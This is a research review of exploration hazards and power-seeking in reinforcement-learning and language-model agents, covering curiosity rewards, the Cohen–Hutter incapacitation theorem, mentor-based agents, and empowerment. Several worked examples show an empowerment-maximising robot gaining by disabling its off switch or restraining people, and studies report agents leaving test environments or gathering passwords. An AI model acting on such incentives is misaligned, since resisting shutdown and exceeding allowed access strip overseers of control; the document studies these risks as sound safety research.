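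Agents using inverse-dynamics features collected more points than random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games, or about 71 per cent over most of the training period. Random play is a weak baseline, and curious agents did worse than that in some games, including *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*. Burda and colleagues think game design may partly explain the good results. Designers lead players through a series of new challenges and reward them along the way, so an agent looking for novelty tends to find points too. These games are therefore a favourable test, because building sites and chemical plants are not designed to make the most surprising places the safest.

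Staying alive can take an agent outside normal conditions, even in a game. When one curious agent controlled both paddles in *Pong*, its rallies grew so long that the emulator, the program that runs the game, reached a limit. The emulator then cycled through random background colours and stopped responding to the agent's actions.

### How one objective leads to both

Death matters to a curious agent only through its effect on the discounted sum of its future rewards.

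Suppose an agent can either jump over a hazard or wait in a safe corner. Each jump earns a bonus of 1 but carries a 10 per cent risk of death, while waiting earns 0.1 per step. Assume for simplicity that the bonuses never fade and that the discount factor γ is 0.99. Waiting forever is then worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10.

If death sends the agent back to the start of the game, it has to cross 100 steps of familiar rooms, with no reward, before it can jump again. The value V of continuing to jump is

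V = 1 + 0.99 × (0.9V + 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ × V)

which gives about 13.7, so the agent jumps. If death is final, the last term disappears and V falls to about 9.2, so the agent does better to wait. Now suppose that death opens a new level worth 2 points per step. Arriving there is worth 200, and the agent's best plan is to walk straight into the hazard. Its curiosity and the risk per jump are the same in all three cases.

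The *Breakout* agent resembles the first case, except that it finds novelty by surviving, so a restart only delays it. The skull is also a version of the first case. Burda and colleagues let the novelty reward continue past "game over", because an agent that loses all future reward when a game ends may become too cautious. They compare it to a person trying a tricky manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room, who would only have to replay the dull early part after failing. In runs without a game score, agents with this setting explored more rooms. The game points did stop at "game over", but an agent that had already collected every point it could reliably get had few left to lose.

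That design suits a simulator, where the agent can always restart, but a robot that breaks its arm may not be able to. Changing the formula so that death ends all reward doesn't fully solve the problem, because the agent still has to learn which actions are fatal. In a game it can learn this by dying a few hundred times, which a robot may not be able to do.

Curiosity can also kill an agent that gets no reward from the hazard itself. *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) tested agents in a small grid world with lava, which ended the episode, next to slippery ice, on which agents could not control where they ended up. Over 10,000 steps, an agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most new states, but it often slid into the lava while trying to learn to predict the ice. Its measure of information gain wrongly counted irreducible noise as something it could learn.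 The same attraction to noise can make an agent waste time in front of a television. An agent rewarded for empowerment never died, because it never left its starting place. Adding the two rewards together produced more discoveries per death, although the advantage was smaller for agents that had to learn their own representation of the grid from images.

### A theorem about trying everything

All these agents could die and start again. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that can't. It drops the assumption, made in much of reinforcement learning theory, that an agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake. "Curiosity" in the title means exploration in general, and the agents explore to find more of an ordinary reward, which lies between 0 and 1 at each step.

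They measure an agent's performance by its value, a weighted average of the rewards it can expect from now on, which also lies between 0 and 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, with probability 1, the gap between its value and the best value achievable from its current position shrinks to zero. This must hold in every computable environment, meaning one whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. An agent that has fallen into a permanent trap can still meet this standard, because no other behaviour would do better from there.

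The theorem also needs the No Heaven assumption, which is that the agent's value never approaches 1 in the real environment, meaning that no course of action leads to nearly perfect reward forever.

The proof first shows that such an agent must try everything. Suppose the agent keeps coming across an unmarked switch, presses it ten times and then never again. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one until the eleventh press, which brings maximum reward forever. A program could simulate this world, so the agent must do well there too. Because the agent never presses an eleventh time, it has the same experiences in both worlds and behaves identically. Each time it passes the switch in the second world, pressing it would give a value of 1, but the agent's own value stays below 1 by some fixed margin. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the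 starting assumption. The same reasoning rules out stopping after any number of presses. It also applies to any fixed sequence of actions that a program could specify, started from any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

Now suppose the agent keeps returning to a situation in which some sequence of actions would destroy it with probability at least ε. The agent will try this sequence without limit, and its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 per cent, that chance is about 37 per cent after 100 attempts and 0.004 per cent after 1,000. Therefore, with probability 1, either something destroys the agent or its opportunities to destroy itself eventually stop. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world that could no longer destroy itself, whatever it did, would have lost much of its ability to act.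 They prove a slightly weaker version of this result for agents whose shortfall disappears only on average.

The agent in this proof presses the switch because it can never rule out that one more press would benefit it, not because danger attracts it. The same argument applies to any event, good or bad, so Cohen and colleagues describe the destruction as accidental.

They also point out that the known asymptotically optimal agents all end up destroyed or incapacitated. Two of them, BayesExp and Inq, explore by seeking information gain, which in theory protects an agent from the noisy television problem. Even a perfect solution to that problem would therefore not, by itself, prevent an agent from being destroyed or incapacitated.

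### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns an agent that runs forever and gives no timescale, so a machine could work safely for a century without contradicting it. It also applies only to agents guaranteed to learn to do well in every computable world. Practical agents have no such guarantee, and many explore less as training goes on. The conclusion does not apply to an agent that stops exploring, although that agent may miss something valuable.

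Cohen and colleagues give an example in which it is rational to stop exploring. An agent can choose an action that always gives a reward of 0.5, or an uncertain one that gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a probability of one half that the date will never come, and its discount factor is 0.9. At the start, trying the uncertain action once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. Once the action has failed at step 100, the probability that it will ever give a reward has fallen to 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, which is less than 0.5, so the agent stops trying. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and he was not asymptotically optimal either, because he never tried it.

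The term "incapacitation" is also broad enough to include an agent that people have enclosed so well that nothing it does can destroy it. Cohen and colleagues concede that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which has no means of destroying itself. The theorem may therefore hold for an agent in a closed simulation without being a cause for alarm.

The theorem is most relevant to future attempts to build an agent that can eventually master any environment without help. That goal is close to asymptotic optimality, so the theorem gives engineers a reason to choose a less ambitious one.

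### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to a mentor, who could be a person or another agent that people already trust. Mentee estimates how much its beliefs would change if it let the mentor act for a while, and the larger the expected change, the more likely it is to hand over control. The rest of the time, it takes the action with the highest expected reward according to its current beliefs.

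The probability that Mentee defers to its mentor provably falls to zero over time. Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it can gain only a finite amount of information. If it kept deferring with more than some fixed probability, it would have to gain an infinite amount. In the long run, Mentee also provably earns at least as much reward as its mentor would.

In a test on a 10-by-10 grid, each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a permanent trap, and an agent that entered one lost 30 points at every step from then on. The mentor knew where all the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, and it deferred to the mentor on only about 7 per cent of steps. The other agents explored until they fell into traps. The result is encouraging, but few human supervisors know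 every danger, as this mentor did.

A simpler arrangement is to let the agent explore while a person blocks dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues accept that this is better than using a mentor if the person can recognise the danger in time. They argue that a mentor helps when a dangerous plan is so long and unfamiliar that a person wouldn't see the danger in it, but would never carry it out either.

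Mentee's guarantee covers only its exploration. When it acts on its own beliefs, it may still generalise badly and destroy itself. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent meant to close this gap. The agent treats a huge loss as possible, even though the true rewards never fall below 0. Once it has been earning high rewards for a while, it prefers carrying on as before to trying an untested scheme that might bring the loss. If its predicted value drops below a fixed threshold, a mentor takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own optimising never triggers an event before a mentor has triggered it, as long as the event is simple enough to describe. For example, if no mentor ever wrecks the machine, the agent's optimising won't either, provided that "wrecked" has a short enough formal definition. Like the results for Mentee, this proof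 is about an idealised agent.

### Robots and software in practice

No published research appears to show that a curiosity reward led a physical robot to damage itself or its surroundings. Physical robots have learned from intrinsic rewards, but the evidence on hazards comes from other kinds of exploration.

Robot researchers take the hazards seriously. *The Open Ant* (2026), which describes a robot built for reinforcement learning research, states that a learning algorithm's random exploration must not damage the robot. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) studies a ground robot that must reach a goal without tipping over, getting stuck or setting off a landmine, and reports experiments in simulation and on hardware. Neither robot was driven by curiosity, but a curious robot would face the same physical limits.

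Training in simulation avoids the damage but can teach behaviour that fails on a real robot. In an early experiment with the Open Ant, an agent earned high reward in simulation by jittering the robot's feet rapidly, which didn't work on the real machine. *SafeExplorer* (2026) describes a method in which a recovery controller intervenes during training. The method reduced the number of falls, all of them simulated, and its designers say it doesn't replace emergency stops or human supervision. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) compares robots with and without curiosity. Those without it reached about 81 per cent success but needed twice as much training. The comparison measures learning, so it doesn't show how many collisions or falls the same curiosity would cause in hardware.

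No research appears to document a curiosity bonus leading a software agent to delete data, spend money or break into a system, either. The closest experiment is *ScreenExplorer* (Niu, Ji and colleagues, 2025). It trained a small vision-language model, which reads both images and text, to operate a Linux desktop with a mouse, a keyboard and access to live websites. Part of the agent's reward was the error of a model that predicted the next screen, and other parts were for making the screen change.

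The agent sometimes got stuck opening news items and video sites, a real-world example of the noisy-TV problem. It also did things that could matter more in another setting. When a browser warning about copy protection appeared, the agent said it intended to enable the feature so that it could watch a story. On a shopping site, it proposed to look at a pair of jeans and "consider adding them to the cart". Niu and colleagues don't report that it bought anything, but their reward distinguishes a product page from an order confirmation only by how different each looks from earlier screens. They measured how varied the screens were, and deleting a file could raise that measure as easily as opening one.

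Each of their episodes lasted only ten steps and began from the same desktop, which limited what could go wrong. However, resetting a machine doesn't undo effects outside it. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey, points out that an agent learning by trial and error may delete data or send requests to outside services that restarting the episode can't undo. Game agents never had this problem, because the emulator contained everything they could affect.

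Researchers continued to add such bonuses to language-model agents in 2026. *What You Think is What You See* (2026) used curiosity to make vision-language agents test and correct their predictions. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) gave a search agent a small bonus for retrieving a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the same batch had retrieved. The bonus didn't appear necessary for improving the agent's abilities, though a computing fault cut that run short. Looking up paragraphs is safe, so the experiment reveals little about hazards. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) trained language-model agents to explore unfamiliar environments before starting a task. It warns that agents better at discovering tools may use them in unexpected ways, and recommends permission controls, monitoring, restricted environments and human oversight of high-stakes actions.

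## Is an agent that maximises empowerment a power-seeker?

An agent that maximises empowerment seeks influence over its future states. Power-seeking means choosing actions that keep or widen the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, including by avoiding shutdown. In theory, the two are nearly the same, so an agent that maximises empowerment would gain by disabling its off switch. It is less clear how strongly a trained agent would act on this incentive, which depends on the time horizon used to measure empowerment, how the agent estimates it and which states count as distinct.

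### Control in bits

Empowerment borrows an idea from the theory of communication. The capacity of a telephone line is the most information that a sender can get through it. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv treated an agent's actions as the message and what the agent later senses as the signal that arrives. The n-step empowerment of a state s is

Eₙ(s) = max I(A; S′)

where A is a sequence of n actions starting in s, and S′ is the state in which it ends. I is their mutual information, the number of bits that S′ reveals about A. The maximum runs over all the probabilities with which the agent could choose among the sequences, so Eₙ measures what the agent could do, whatever it actually does.

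If every action has a definite result, the formula reduces to log₂ of the number of states the agent can reach in n steps. One example is a robot on a large grid that can move one cell up, down, left or right, or stay still.

| Situation | States it can reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor, one step | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Corner, one step | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Open floor, two steps | 13 | 3.70 bits |
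| Switched off | 1 | 0 bits |

In the corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave the robot in place. On open floor, there are 25 possible two-step sequences but only 13 end points, because up then left leads to the same cell as left then up. A robot that rewards itself for empowerment will leave the corner for the open floor.

The number of sequences grows quickly, to almost 10 million at ten steps. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes empowerment as hard to compute and proposes a measure of people's power based on the range of goals they can attain.

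### A coin and an off switch

In another hypothetical example, a person stands beside the grid and tosses a fair coin before the robot moves. On heads, she switches the robot off and takes it away. The final state is then "off" whichever two moves the robot had chosen, so the moves can't be inferred from it. On tails, the robot keeps its full 3.70 bits. Averaged over the two outcomes, its two-step empowerment is 1.85 bits.

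Disabling the switch brings the figure back to 3.70. The gain is larger for an agent that adds up its rewards over time. Suppose the person tosses the coin every two moves, the robot receives its current empowerment as a reward at the start of each round, and the discount factor is 0.9 per round. With a working switch, the total V satisfies

V = 1.85 + 0.9 × ½ × V

which gives about 3.4. With the switch disabled, the total is 3.70 / (1 − 0.9) = 37. Even if disabling it takes a whole round, during which the person still tosses her coin, the plan is worth 1.85 + 0.45 × 37 = 18.5. The reward formula has no term for the switch or the person, but the robot still does better by removing the switch.

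The result changes if the robot's own behaviour determines when the person intervenes. Suppose she switches it off only when it enters one marked cell at the edge of its two-step range. The robot can still bring about 13 different outcomes, one of which is now "off", so its empowerment stays at 3.70 bits. A button that only the robot could press would add a fourteenth outcome and raise its empowerment to 3.81 bits. An agent that adds up future rewards would still not press it, because its empowerment would be zero from then on. A shutdown lowers empowerment when the agent can't control it through its own actions, and people need that kind of shutdown if they want the final say over a machine.

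Other people can reduce the robot's empowerment without touching the switch. Suppose that on half of its moves, someone picks the robot up and puts it down at random on one of the five cells it could have reached. Each action then leads to the intended cell with probability 0.6 and to each of the others with probability 0.1. The capacity is log₂ 5 minus the entropy of that outcome, or 2.32 − 1.77 = 0.55 bits, so the robot has lost about three-quarters of its empowerment.

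A person who always pushed the robot one cell to the left would not reduce its empowerment, because the robot could allow for the push. Someone wandering unpredictably in another part of the grid would not reduce it either, as long as they never interfered with the robot. Unpredictable interference would reduce it, so the robot has a reason to avoid or restrain people who interfere in this way, or to make them more predictable. Prediction-error curiosity would instead give the robot a reason to seek out unpredictable people.

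### Power as a means to other goals

The best-known mathematical result on power-seeking concerns agents whose reward can be almost anything. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They draw a reward function R at random, work out the largest discounted total V that the agent could collect from state s under R, leave out the reward for s itself, and average over many draws:

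power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

The factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step. Suppose each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 0.5, the average value of one draw. An agent that can choose between two states and remain in either has power 0.67, the average value of the larger of two draws.

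Under their theorem, if the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, perhaps with the states relabelled, then the first action tends to give more power and tends to be optimal. Here "tends to" means that if you rearrange any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the arrangements strictly favour the larger set of options as strictly favour the smaller one.

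Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a room with two places where it can stay, and it cares only about its average reward in the long run. If the three rewards are 1, 2 and 3, there are six ways to assign them. Shutting down is best in the two where it earns the 3, and entering the room is best in the other four. If the room had 13 places and all the rewards differed, entering it would be best in 13 of every 14 assignments. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to *Pac-Man*. Dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open, so most reward functions favour survival, even those unrelated to the game's score.

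The shutdown result depends on several conditions:

- The world has a finite number of states and actions, and the agent can see which state it is in.
- The agent follows an optimal policy.
- The agent maximises its long-run average reward, which corresponds to a discount factor of 1.
- Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave, and there are other states in which it could remain.

For smaller discount factors, Turner and colleagues prove a version that requires symmetries they call hard to satisfy. They also note that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results don't prove that superintelligent machines will seek power. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to a wide range of non-optimal decision procedures and shows that the tendency to seek power gets stronger as more power is at stake. It also proposes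 penalising an agent for changes in what it is able to do, whether it gains or loses power.

### Power as the goal itself

An empowerment maximiser is rewarded for control itself, whereas control is useful to the agents in that theorem because it helps them obtain something else. *AGI safety from first principles*, an essay on the risks of advanced AI, distinguishes agents that want power as a means to other goals from agents that want it for its own sake, and says that researchers haven't explored the second kind in much depth.

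The argument that an empowerment maximiser avoids shutdown is shorter than Turner's and doesn't require counting reward functions. Empowerment is never negative, and it is zero at every horizon in a state the agent can't leave, so shutdown gives the lowest possible total reward. The agent therefore does better by staying on whenever that lets it keep any influence.

Turner and colleagues also give an example in which the option with more power is usually not the one that earns the most reward. An agent can go north, from where it can reach three final states, or north-east, which is in effect a shortcut to two of them. With random rewards between 0 and 1, north has more power, 0.75 against 0.67. But north is the better choice only when the best of the three states is the one the shortcut can't reach, which happens a third of the time, so an agent with an ordinary goal would usually take the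 shortcut. An empowerment maximiser that looked ahead to the final states would go north every time, because three reachable outcomes give it 1.58 bits of empowerment and two give it only 1.

Power and empowerment also grow at different rates as options increase. If an agent can move immediately to any of k states and stay there, and the rewards are random as before, its power is k/(k + 1). That is 0.67 for two states, 0.93 for 13 and 0.99 for 100, so beyond a few dozen states, extra options hardly help with a typical goal. Empowerment for the same numbers of states is 1, 3.70 and 6.64 bits, and it rises by one bit each time the number of states doubles. The comparison depends on rewards having a fixed upper limit, but for many practical goals the benefit of extra options levels off more like power than it keeps growing like empowerment.

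Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that earlier work was wrong to treat power-seeking only as a way of securing future reward. They describe an agent choosing between two regions with the same short-term reward, one where it has many possible actions and one where it has few. An agent that cares only about that reward might be indifferent, while an empowerment maximiser prefers the region where it has more control.

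The example is sound, but their argument for the broader claim, that an ideal reward-maximising agent also ends up maximising its empowerment, has a weak step. They define an approximation that equals the agent's true empowerment minus an error, and show that the error shrinks as the agent learns. The approximation therefore rises towards the true value, but this doesn't show that the agent moves to states where the true value is higher. The paper reports no experiments.

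### Where the two measures disagree

Turner and colleagues argue that their definition captures control better than empowerment does, and give cases in which empowerment produces odd results. In one, the result depends on the choice of horizon. A robot must leave a hall for one of two rooms on its first step, return to the hall on its second, and so on. Its empowerment is 1 bit after an odd number of steps, when it could be in either room, and 0 after an even number, when it can only be in the hall. Empowerment therefore keeps alternating between these values as the horizon grows, while Turner and colleagues' measure converges because it gives weight to every future step.

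Another difficulty is that empowerment counts the places an agent can reach but not the routes it can take to them. Suppose a robot is in a building with two corridors, each leading to its own room. In a second building, each corridor leads to both rooms. In either building the robot can be in one of two corridors after one step and one of two rooms after two, so its empowerment is 1 bit at each horizon. But only in the second building can it choose its room independently of its corridor. If each corridor and room carries a random reward between 0 and 1, the best route collects 1.33 on average in the second building and 1.23 in the first. Turner and colleagues accept that one could adjust empowerment to count whole routes instead of end points. The second building would then score 2 bits and the first 1.

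Both measures are flawed because they credit an agent with abilities it doesn't know how to use. A person could, in principle, pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say they have the power to win. Turner and colleagues suggest measuring power under the policies an agent knows. Effective empowerment similarly measures influence under the actions the agent actually takes, rather than the best possible choice of actions.

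The incentive in the coin example remains despite these disagreements, because both measures give shutdown a low value. The disagreements matter more when someone uses empowerment to judge which of two working agents has more control.

### The critics of instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with many different final goals will pursue the same intermediate ones, such as resources and survival. Philosophers have recently questioned how strongly the power-seeking theorems support this claim. Some of their objections do not apply to an empowerment maximiser, because its final goal is known.

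In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) represents ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing them at random, without favouring any outcome in advance. Tarsney concludes that the claim that artificial agents pursue power by default contains some truth but may be of limited use for prediction, because without information about an agent's goals we can't always tell which of its options gives it more power. Prediction becomes easier when the agent has a good chance of near-absolute power.

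An agent that maximises empowerment avoids that difficulty, because every state has a number and any two can be compared. But the number does not depend on what the options are. A robot that can reach a hospital or a school has as much empowerment as one that can reach two identical car parks.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) raises several objections to the inference from the theorems to human disempowerment. One is that something can be useful for an agent's goals without the agent being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. This is a good reply to an argument about agents with unknown or mixed goals, but an agent rewarded only for empowerment has no competing values to restrain it. Its designers would have to supply them,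 for example by adding a reward for a task, and the outcome would then depend on how they weighted the two rewards.

Another objection is to the use of rearranged rewards. Thorstad points out that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them, so knowing what holds for most rearrangements is little help in predicting what a particular agent will do. This objection doesn't affect the case of empowerment either, because the argument there uses the agent's actual reward.

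Thorstad's "Dreamland" thought experiment is harder to dismiss. In it, designers replace the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. The agent can move freely between them but can never leave. If more options made a destination more likely to be optimal, as the theorem implies, most agents would enter Dreamland, and designers could easily remove the threat. But if a sophisticated agent would recognise that all these states are equivalent, then counting states is also a poor way to predict whether agents would resist shutdown.

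An empowerment maximiser does count states, so the trick might work on it. A Dreamland of 1,000 states, each within one step of all the others, offers about 10 bits of empowerment, compared with 2.32 for one step on the open grid. A television with a remote control that could select any of 1,000 channels would offer the same amount. This is a counterpart to the noisy-TV problem, with perfect control over something trivial in place of noise.

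But a longer horizon weakens the trap. Dreamland never offers more than 10 bits, or about 1,000 states, while the number of cells the agent can reach on an open grid keeps growing and passes 1,000 at 22 steps. The agent would also lose empowerment if a person might pull it out of Dreamland at random, so it would have a reason to prevent that. The trap also works only if the agent's description of the world distinguishes the designers' 1,000 states.

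Thorstad's remaining objection, which applies to both kinds of agent, is that the theorems show only that agents tend to keep their options open, and a further argument is needed to conclude that they would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad cites work by Dmitri Gallow suggesting that disempowering people might even close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. In terms of empowerment, a person who responds reliably to requests gives the agent more outcomes to choose from, while one who interferes at random takes some away. The agent therefore has an incentive to keep people useful and predictable, which need not involve a takeover but isn't the same as leaving them in charge.

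### Short horizons, estimates and small worlds

A short horizon seems like a safeguard. If the person in the grid example won't toss her coin for three moves, the robot's two-step empowerment is 3.70 bits with or without the switch. A robot that moves to whichever state has the highest two-step empowerment would therefore ignore the switch.

However, a learning agent has two horizons. One is the number of steps n over which it measures empowerment, and the other is how far into the future it adds up rewards, which depends on γ. Even with n = 1, an agent with γ close to 1 will avoid shutdown, because shutdown would end the rewards from every later step. Designers would have to shorten both horizons to remove the incentive to avoid shutdown, and the agent would then be less able to plan anything useful.

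*AGI safety from first principles* argues that humanity's conquest of the world needed only many individuals extending their own influence a little, for example by inventing a slightly better tool, and not anyone planning over centuries. The essay suggests that evolution gave people a direct drive towards power, which makes it hard to tell how much of their behaviour comes from calculating that power would be useful. By this reasoning, an agent could seek power for its own sake without much ability to plan.

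The same essay distinguishes the objective that designers train an agent on from the goals the agent ends up with. A robot trained on empowerment in a grid might learn to stay away from walls without representing control as such. It would then have no particular reason to disable a switch it had never seen. The mathematical argument concerns an agent that actually maximises empowerment, which training may not produce.

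In small worlds, agents that seek empowerment often look cautious, like the one in Mantiuk and colleagues' lava world that never left its starting place. *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (2019) treats this caution as an advantage and calls a state safe for an agent when its actions there can lead to a wide variety of future states. In one experiment, empowerment was lower in corners and inside a tunnel, where the agent had less effective control. Adding an empowerment bonus to the task reward could make the agent prefer a longer, safer path over a short, dangerous one.

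Turner and colleagues give a similar example of a room with a vase. Breaking the vase permanently removes options, so optimal agents tend not to break it straight away. In both examples the agent preserves its own future options, which happens to match what people want when it means avoiding a dangerous tunnel or leaving a vase intact. The same preference works against people when it leads the agent to avoid an off switch.

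### Measuring empowerment in game-playing agents

Researchers have also measured empowerment in agents trained for other purposes. In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) compared empowerment with two other intrinsic rewards to find which best reflects sensible behaviour. Training a new agent for each reward is slow, so they recorded existing agents for over 2 billion steps in three Atari games and *Minecraft*, then calculated all three rewards from the recordings. Some of the agents had learned from the game's score, some from curiosity and some from both. One acted at random, and another did nothing.

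To make the calculation feasible, they shrank every image to 8 × 8 pixels with four levels of brightness. They measured empowerment over one step, as how much seeing the next image reduces uncertainty about the agent's last action. This measures the influence the agent actually used, not the most it could have had. They compared each measure with the task reward and with the agent's similarity to human players, defined as the overlap between the images the agent encountered and those the humans encountered.

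| Measure | Correlation with task reward | Correlation with human similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of images seen | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Information gain | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Empowerment | 0.41 | 0.66 |

Empowerment came last in both comparisons. One reason may be that a single step is too short to capture strategy. An agent that moves a paddle around visibly changes the next image whether or not it is playing well. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, two agents had high empowerment but low scores. The correlations come from only 26 combinations of agent and game, and they don't show what an agent would do if it were trained on empowerment, because none of these agents was trained that way.

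### Measuring empowerment in language-model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, proposed effective empowerment as a way to measure the general ability of agents that read and write text, without writing a test for every task. Their method picks a moment in a recorded run and a random later moment, usually not far ahead. It then measures how much better the later observation can be predicted from the current observation and action together than from the current observation alone. Neural networks make both predictions, so that two descriptions of the same situation in different words count as nearly the same state.

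Unlike channel capacity, this measure depends on the actions the agent actually takes. An agent that always takes the same action in a given state has an effective empowerment of zero, however much it could do, because the state already determines its action. Song and colleagues get varied actions by giving their agents many goals, but an agent that pursued one dangerous plan with complete consistency could score very low.

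They first tested the estimates in a small grid and in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, where they could compute the true values. The two agreed well, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. An agent shut in by immovable boxes had little empowerment, one with an open route had more, and one surrounded by boxes it could push had the most. When the researchers stopped instructing a model to reason step by step before acting, its rewards fell, and its empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle. With more boxes or disks, the agents used a smaller share of the influence theoretically available to them.

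On simulated websites, empowerment closely followed task performance in three of the four domains tested. On the shopping site the relationship was flat, perhaps because the difficulty lay in reasoning about prices. In a customer-service test with airline tasks, three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model had empowerment scores of 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits, in the same order as their rewards. With retail tasks, which all three nearly always failed, the order reversed. The smaller models invented many invalid commands, and the method counted the resulting variety of error messages as influence.

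In another case, a Qwen model did badly on tasks in a copy of the discussion site Reddit but still had fairly high empowerment. In about 40 per cent of its runs, it had left the test environment for outside addresses, most often the real Reddit. Song and colleagues think the model confused the copy with the original, and they treat the high score as inflated. That is reasonable when measuring ability, but the score was still useful for monitoring because it reflected the agent's access to places it wasn't supposed to reach.

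In their closest test of power-seeking, they removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so an agent had to find a username and password on another page, whose address was in its instructions, and type them in. GPT-4o with a short memory logged in in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. Most of the reliable difference came from password entries, and the difference for usernames wasn't statistically significant. True empowerment can't be negative, so the estimates must contain errors of around a tenth of a bit.

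The experiment shows that the empowerment estimate rises when an agent gains access, without anyone having to list logins as something to watch for. The tasks required the login, so the result isn't evidence that an agent seeks access for its own sake. Song and colleagues say that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is power-seeking. They also tested models much weaker than those of 2026.

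They suggest that future work could train language-model agents to maximise this estimate, but warn that doing so could lead to unsafe exploration or to agents gaming the measure. Their results indicate that an agent might raise its score by sending invalid commands that produce varied error messages, by leaving its test environment or by collecting passwords. The first would mostly waste time, but the other two would give the agent real power.

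## Does it help to reward the agent for people's empowerment instead?

Rewarding an agent for a person's empowerment instead of its own removes its direct reason to collect influence for itself, so it can leave that influence to people. The agent still needs no stated task. For example, it can clear a path without asking where the person is going. In small tests, this reward has helped both simulated and real people. However, it doesn't reliably make the agent accept shutdown, and it can harm people whose empowerment it leaves out.

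### From the robot's influence to the person's

The best-known version of this idea is a proposed replacement for Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, under which a robot must not harm people, must obey them and must protect itself, in that order of priority. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, point out that robots can't apply a word like "harm", and that even courts argue over what it covers. They propose three quantities that a robot could calculate instead. The robot's own empowerment replaces self-protection. The person's empowerment, calculated in the same way from her actions and the state she ends up in, replaces keeping her safe. The amount of influence the person's actions have on the robot's later state replaces obedience.

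Suppose a person stands in the corner of a grid with a heavy box on each open side. She can only stay where she is, so her one-step empowerment is 0 bits. If the robot removes one box, she can reach two cells, counting her own, and has 1 bit. If it removes both, she can reach three cells and has 1.58 bits. The robot is therefore rewarded for freeing her, regardless of where she wants to go. Obeying her commands also gives her influence over the robot. If it ignores four spoken commands, she has 0 bits of influence, and if it reliably does a different thing for each, she has 2 bits.

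Salge and Polani offer these measures as a guide that comes second to the robot's main job, and don't claim that they fully account for ethical behaviour. They consider a kill switch too crude, since stopping a robot during a vital task could hurt someone. Their robot would keep some of the incentive to avoid shutdown, because its own empowerment is one of their three quantities. Later proposals drop that quantity and reward the agent for the person's influence, either alone or together with a task.

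### Helping without guessing the goal

The usual alternative is goal inference, in which an assistant watches what a person does, works out what she wants and helps her get it. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* (short for "assistance via empowerment"), compared the two approaches. Their assistant's reward is

R = R_original + c × E_human

where R_original covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, E_human is the person's empowerment, and c is a weight that the designers choose.

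In one test, four boxes surrounded a simulated person in the middle of a grid, and the assistant could move them.

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidate goals including the true one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidate goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

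Goal inference failed when the assistant put a box on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the box, which gave the assistant no further evidence about the goal, and both got stuck. The empowerment assistant kept no list of goals and did not get stuck this way, but the person took almost twice as many steps as with a goal-inference assistant that had a correct short list. Du and colleagues conclude that goal inference works better when the possible goals are few and known.

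They also ran a study in which 20 people played Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could override the player's controls. It was rewarded for successful landings but couldn't see where the flags were. Exact empowerment was too slow to compute, so the researchers simulated ten random continuations from each state and used the variance of the lander's final positions instead. Players landed successfully in 17 per cent of games with an ordinary copilot and in 33 per cent with one that was also rewarded for this variance.

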